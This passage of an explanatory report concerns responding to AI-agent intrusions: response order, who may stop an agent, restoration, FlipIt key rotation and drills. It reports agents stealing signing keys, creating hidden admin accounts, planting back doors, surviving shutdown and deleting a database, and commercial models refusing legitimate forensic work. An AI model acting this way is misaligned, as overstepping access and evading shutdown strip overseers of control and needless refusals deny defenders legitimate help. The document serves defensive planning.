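| Decide in 15 minutes instead of 30 | 100 minutes | 30,000 |
| Use 5-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 18,000 |
| Keep every delay, but limit the agent to 50 records an hour | 115 minutes | About 96 |

The limit helps most because it also applies before anyone notices the intruder. The formula doesn't fit harm that happens all at once. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for any response to prevent it, so only recovery could help.

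### How fast intruders move

Most figures on how fast intruders move come from companies that sell protection against them, and alarming figures help their sales. These figures are still the best available guide to how much time a defender has.

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection software, measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another system. It averaged 29 minutes in criminal intrusions in 2025, and the shortest was 27 seconds. The retailer's staff, who need 50 minutes to detect an intruder and decide what to do, would usually be too late to keep such an intruder on one machine.

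BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* describes Unit 42's review of more than 750 incidents in 2025. Intruders needed 72 minutes to steal data, down from 285 the year before. The 72-minute figure probably describes fast cases rather than the average one.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (September 2026) describes a ransomware attack that took less than 10 hours and would normally have taken people around two weeks. The attacker set the goals, and agents did most of the rest. They mapped the network, searched the company's code for credentials and used them to take master credentials from the system that stored the company's secrets. They also tried to plant back doors in the code that configures its cloud services, but a rule against unreviewed changes stopped them. The attacker had an agent leave behind an 80-page audit of the victim's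 security.

The attacker told Unit 42 about the AI models during the ransom negotiations, and files left on the network supported the account. But this is one case that Unit 42 chose to publish, and the article ends by promoting a Unit 42 service for defending against AI attacks.

Detection usually takes far longer than the retailer's 20 minutes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports that intruders in 2025 had a median of 14 days on a network before anyone detected them, up from 11. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies. Mandiant attributes the overall rise largely to these two groups. An intruder could copy the retailer's whole database in 11 hours, so even a quick response would come too late to prevent that if detection took two weeks.

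Mandiant's figures mostly describe human attackers, and Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches. One criminal group often breaks in and hands the access to another, and the median time from break-in to handoff still fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because a second group may already be inside.

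### The order of work

Once the retailer has decided to act, the order of the steps matters.

1. **Stop the agent's runs.** This includes every copy, every queued task and anything that restarts the agent automatically. A running agent that loses its token may look for another one, as the agent at PocketOS did.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Staff should end open sessions as well as cancel passwords and keys, then try each credential to confirm that it fails.
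3. **Isolate the machines.** Staff cut their network connections but leave them switched on, because a machine's memory may hold evidence that isn't on its disk.
4. **Preserve evidence.** They copy memory, disks, logs and the agent's transcripts to a place the intruder can't reach.
5. **Replace signing keys.** Anyone who has the key that signs tokens can make new ones, so revoking the old tokens isn't enough.
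6. **Rebuild.** Staff replace compromised machines with new ones made from a clean copy, since they can't be sure of finding every change an intruder made.
7. **Search for leftovers.** These include accounts, scheduled jobs and files that would let the intruder back in.
8. **Restore service in stages.** Each permission returns only after the staff have checked the one before.

Some steps can run in parallel if the retailer has enough people. If money is leaving, somebody should also hold outgoing payments at once.

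OpenAI's experience in July shows why recovery needs a separate step for signing keys. On 13 July, a week after the company rebuilt its package server, agents stole the key that signed the server's tokens. OpenAI did not yet know about the theft, so the key still worked when other agents found it on 19 July. OpenAI notes that these agents did not need to keep a hidden program on the server, because they could create a new administrator's token at any time. A search for malicious programs would therefore not have shut them out.

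The clean-up that began on 19 July was much broader than the one two weeks earlier. Responders removed the 22 administrator accounts, disabled the 311 message areas, ended six workloads that agents had created, wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, and began rebuilding the whole cluster with its database and storage. It was still hard to be thorough. An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 on 19 July lasted until 00:55 the next morning. By 23 July staff had reported that every workload using the experimental model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still running with little traffic. The retailer should confirm any shutdown against an independent list of running programs, such as the cloud provider's bill.

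Hugging Face first revoked the credentials it knew the agents had touched, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also rebuilt the compromised machines and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked, along with "immutable infrastructure", in which staff replace servers instead of repairing them. Replacing only the credentials known to be stolen is quicker, but it relies on the logs being complete. The retailer could use its map of the agent's reach to choose which credentials to replace next.

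### Investigating with a model of one's own

Responders need to know which credentials an intruder touched before they can revoke them all, so a slow investigation prolongs the intrusion. Hugging Face's analysis agents listed the affected credentials from the attackers' log and separated real damage from decoy activity. Commercial models had refused this work, so the company now advises defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. It doesn't, however, regard the refusals as an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

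In the September case, the intruder took over the victim's AI service and used it to run further attacks. If a retailer's investigators depended on an account that an intruder had taken over, the retailer might have to choose between cutting off the intruder and continuing the investigation. The spare model should therefore run under a separate account, on machines that the agents can't reach.

Investigators also need evidence. OpenAI's responders preserved the agents' files on an outside service, which is how they found the link to Hugging Face. If they had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to learn whose systems their agents had entered.

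### Stopping at once or watching longer

Stopping an intruder also alerts it that it has been detected. As van Dijk, Juels and colleagues point out in *FlipIt* (2013), defenders who detect a skilled intruder often conceal this, because an intruder who knows may change methods and evade detection again. Watching the intruder before acting can also reveal its other ways in. In Unit 42's September case, the agents had set up overlapping ways to return, including login keys, cloud accounts and changes to the software pipeline. A defender who removed only one of them would have warned the attacker and left the rest in place.

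The risk of watching an intruder before cutting off its access depends on what it can do in the meantime. Two more hours at five records a second would expose 36,000 more customers, while the limit of 50 an hour would keep that to 100. Watching is reasonable only if firm limits already apply and somebody is ready to cut off access immediately. Even then, two hours is a fifth of a ten-hour intrusion, so it is much riskier to watch an agent for days, as a defender might once have done with a slow human intruder.

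If the refund agent itself is misbehaving, the retailer has little reason to delay cutting it off, because the agent's transcript and the refund service's log already contain most of what staff would learn by watching it. If a person is directing an intruder's agents, staff might take a short time to find the other ways in and then close them all at once. Unit 42 recommends automating the cutoff so that one action revokes credentials, ends sessions, freezes software pipelines and isolates cloud accounts.

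OpenAI decided on 27 June to let the test continue, but nobody had limited what the agents could do in the meantime, so this was not watching in the sense used here.

### Who may order a stop

Responders lose time if they have to find a senior manager in the middle of the night before they can act. To limit delays, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its reasoning monitors surfacing concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they may end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

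The rule requires anyone who wants to continue to justify it, whereas in June the staff had an accurate alert and still needed a reason to stop. It would probably have helped on 19 July too, if it had covered the security tool that raised the alert at 12:03. Even if the staff had used both half hours in full, they would have paused the runs by 13:03, before the theft of the 956 secrets, which OpenAI's timeline puts at 14:43.

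An hour is still long enough for an agent to issue more than 2,500 commands, and the average intruder in CrowdStrike's data reaches a second system in half that time. CrowdStrike's August *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes an "LLMjacking" campaign that used stolen access to AI models to make nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Only software can respond that fast. OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't answer.

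Automatic stops will sometimes be wrong. A stop is worth its cost if

chance that the alarm is real × harm the stop would prevent > cost of the stop

Suppose stopping one refund agent for an hour costs $100, mostly to pay staff for handling its 17 tickets, and would prevent $5,000 of harm if the alarm were real. The stop is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. Stopping payroll on payday might cost $20,000 and prevent $50,000 of harm, so the chance would have to exceed 40%.

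By this test, a detector could be allowed to stop a refund agent even if only 8% of its alarms were real. But a company with fifty agents and 200 false alarms a day would wrongly stop each agent about four times a day, and its managers would soon switch the automatic stops off. Requiring two flagged calls on the same ticket would reduce this to about one false stop a day across all fifty agents, if false flags were independent.

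The retailer can settle in advance who may take each step.

| Step | Harm if the alarm was false | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one ticket | One customer waits | The monitoring software |
| Stop all copies of the refund agent | About 17 tickets an hour go to staff | The monitoring software or any responder on duty |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | The agent stays off until staff issue new ones | Any responder on duty |
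| Replace the login service's signing key | Every employee and program must log in again | The head of security or a named deputy |
| Restart the agent | None, but an early restart could resume the attack | Someone other than the agent's owner |

The last row matters because the agent's owner has the most to gain from a quick restart. OpenAI plans to specify both who may pause activity and who approves restoration.

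### Restoring service

OpenAI restarted its tests in early July before it understood the implications of the agents' message board and internet access. According to OpenAI, the rebuild had erased the message board only as a side effect. After the second clean-up, the company reviewed workloads one by one and did not let even its lower-risk cyber tests resume automatically.

The refund agent could return to service in four stages. It would first answer general questions, then look up orders, then propose refunds for a person to approve, and finally pay small refunds itself again. Before the first stage, staff should replay the ticket that caused the trouble and confirm that the new controls stop the harmful action even if the model still proposes it.

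If the intruder damaged data, recovery also needs a clean backup. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now destroy backups and the systems that manage logins, so that victims must pay or rebuild. The recommended defence is to keep backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. This also protects against accidents like the deletion at PocketOS.

Restoring a backup can also let the intruder back in. If someone planted an account 14 days before detection, last week's backup contains it. The staff therefore need logs that go back to the start of the intrusion. Some intruders that Mandiant investigated had stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies keep logs for only 90 days.

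### FlipIt and thefts that nobody notices

A stolen credential may never set off an alarm to start this response. The retailer can still shut out an unnoticed thief by replacing credentials on a schedule. FlipIt, a game that researchers at MIT and the security company RSA devised after an attack on RSA, models how often to replace them.

A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any time with a fixed amount of effort, the defender by replacing the password and the attacker by stealing it. Neither knows who has control until they make a move. Each wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while spending little effort on moves.

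Suppose both move at regular intervals, with random starting points, and the defender moves at least as often. Then

attacker's share of the time = defender's interval / (2 × attacker's interval)

If the retailer replaces a password every 10 days and an attacker steals it every 40, the attacker has a one in four chance of stealing it in each 10-day interval. On average the theft comes halfway through, so the attacker has the password for five days. Overall, the attacker has it 12.5% of the time.

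Suppose each replacement costs $50 and each day of the attacker's control costs $200.

| Replace every | Attacker's share of the time | Replacement cost per day | Loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 25% | $2.50 | $50.00 | $52.50 |
| 10 days | 12.5% | $5.00 | $25.00 | $30.00 |
| 5 days | 6.25% | $10.00 | $12.50 | $22.50 |
| 1 day | 1.25% | $50.00 | $2.50 | $52.50 |

The cheapest interval between replacements is about four and a half days. The interval would fall to less than a day if automation cut the cost of a replacement to $2. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise designers to make replacement cheap, for example by running services on virtual machines that staff can quickly restore from a clean copy.

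Replacing keys often enough can also make a rational attacker give up, because each theft then costs more than it earns. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues illustrate this in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* with a company that has 10,000 keys. An attack costs $10,000 and steals them all, and each key is worth $4 a year to the attacker, or $40,000 a year in total. The attacker has to keep the keys for three months to break even, so the company should replace them more often than that. If agents made the attack ten times cheaper, the break-even time would fall to about nine days.

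Fixed schedules work badly against an attacker who can see when a password changes. Someone who knows that a company resets passwords every 90 days can steal each new one right away and keep control almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues recommend random intervals against such an attacker.

FlipIt rests on assumptions that often fail. The retailer has to estimate how often the attacker will strike, and *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) calls the reliance on this prior knowledge a fundamental limitation. It proposes learning a reset schedule from whatever evidence of theft the defender gets. FlipIt also assumes that replacing a credential shuts the attacker out completely, but an intruder who has the signing key can freely make new tokens, so replacing ordinary tokens achieves nothing.

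Replacing a credential doesn't shut out an insider either, because the insider receives the new one. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds an insider who drains part of the resource while the defender controls it. The insider may be malicious, bribed or careless. If the retailer controls a database 87.5% of the time and an insider leaks a fifth of the value during that time, the retailer keeps only 70% of the total. A refund agent that follows injected instructions resembles the careless insider, and the retailer has to limit or stop the agent.

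The most serious problem with this use of FlipIt is that it scores each side by how long it controls the resource. Van Dijk and colleagues intended it for attackers who want lasting control, not those on a single mission. An agent that can copy a database in 11 hours needs the password for only one night. The schedule is therefore most useful for long-lived secrets, such as signing keys and the passwords in a credential broker, and it doesn't replace limits on what each secret can be used for.

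### Drills

The retailer can measure its delays only by rehearsing. A realistic drill uses a test copy of the refund agent and a database of invented customers. One employee plays the intruder and starts on a Saturday night, without telling the staff on duty. A coordinator who knows about the drill makes sure nobody shuts down the real service.

Suppose the retailer has adopted 5-minute tokens and gets these results.

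| Stage | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 20 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Decide | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Revoke | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for the last token to expire | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 60 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Records exposed at five a second | 18,000 | 23,100 |

Deciding took 45 minutes because the responder wasn't sure they had the authority to stop the agent, and revoking took 15 because two copies used credentials missing from the list. These were the main problems, and a better detector would not address them. Both are easy to fix. The retailer can identify them because it timed each step instead of recording only the total.

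The drill should also test whether the response was complete:

- Does every revoked credential fail when somebody tries it?
- Did all 20 copies of the agent stop, and did any restart on their own?
- Can the investigators' model read the logs without refusing?
- How long does it take to restore the backup, and what is missing from it?

The person playing the intruder can hide ten extra accounts and files before the drill starts. If the responders find only eight, they would probably also miss some that a real intruder had left, so the retailer should rebuild machines even when a search seems to have found everything.
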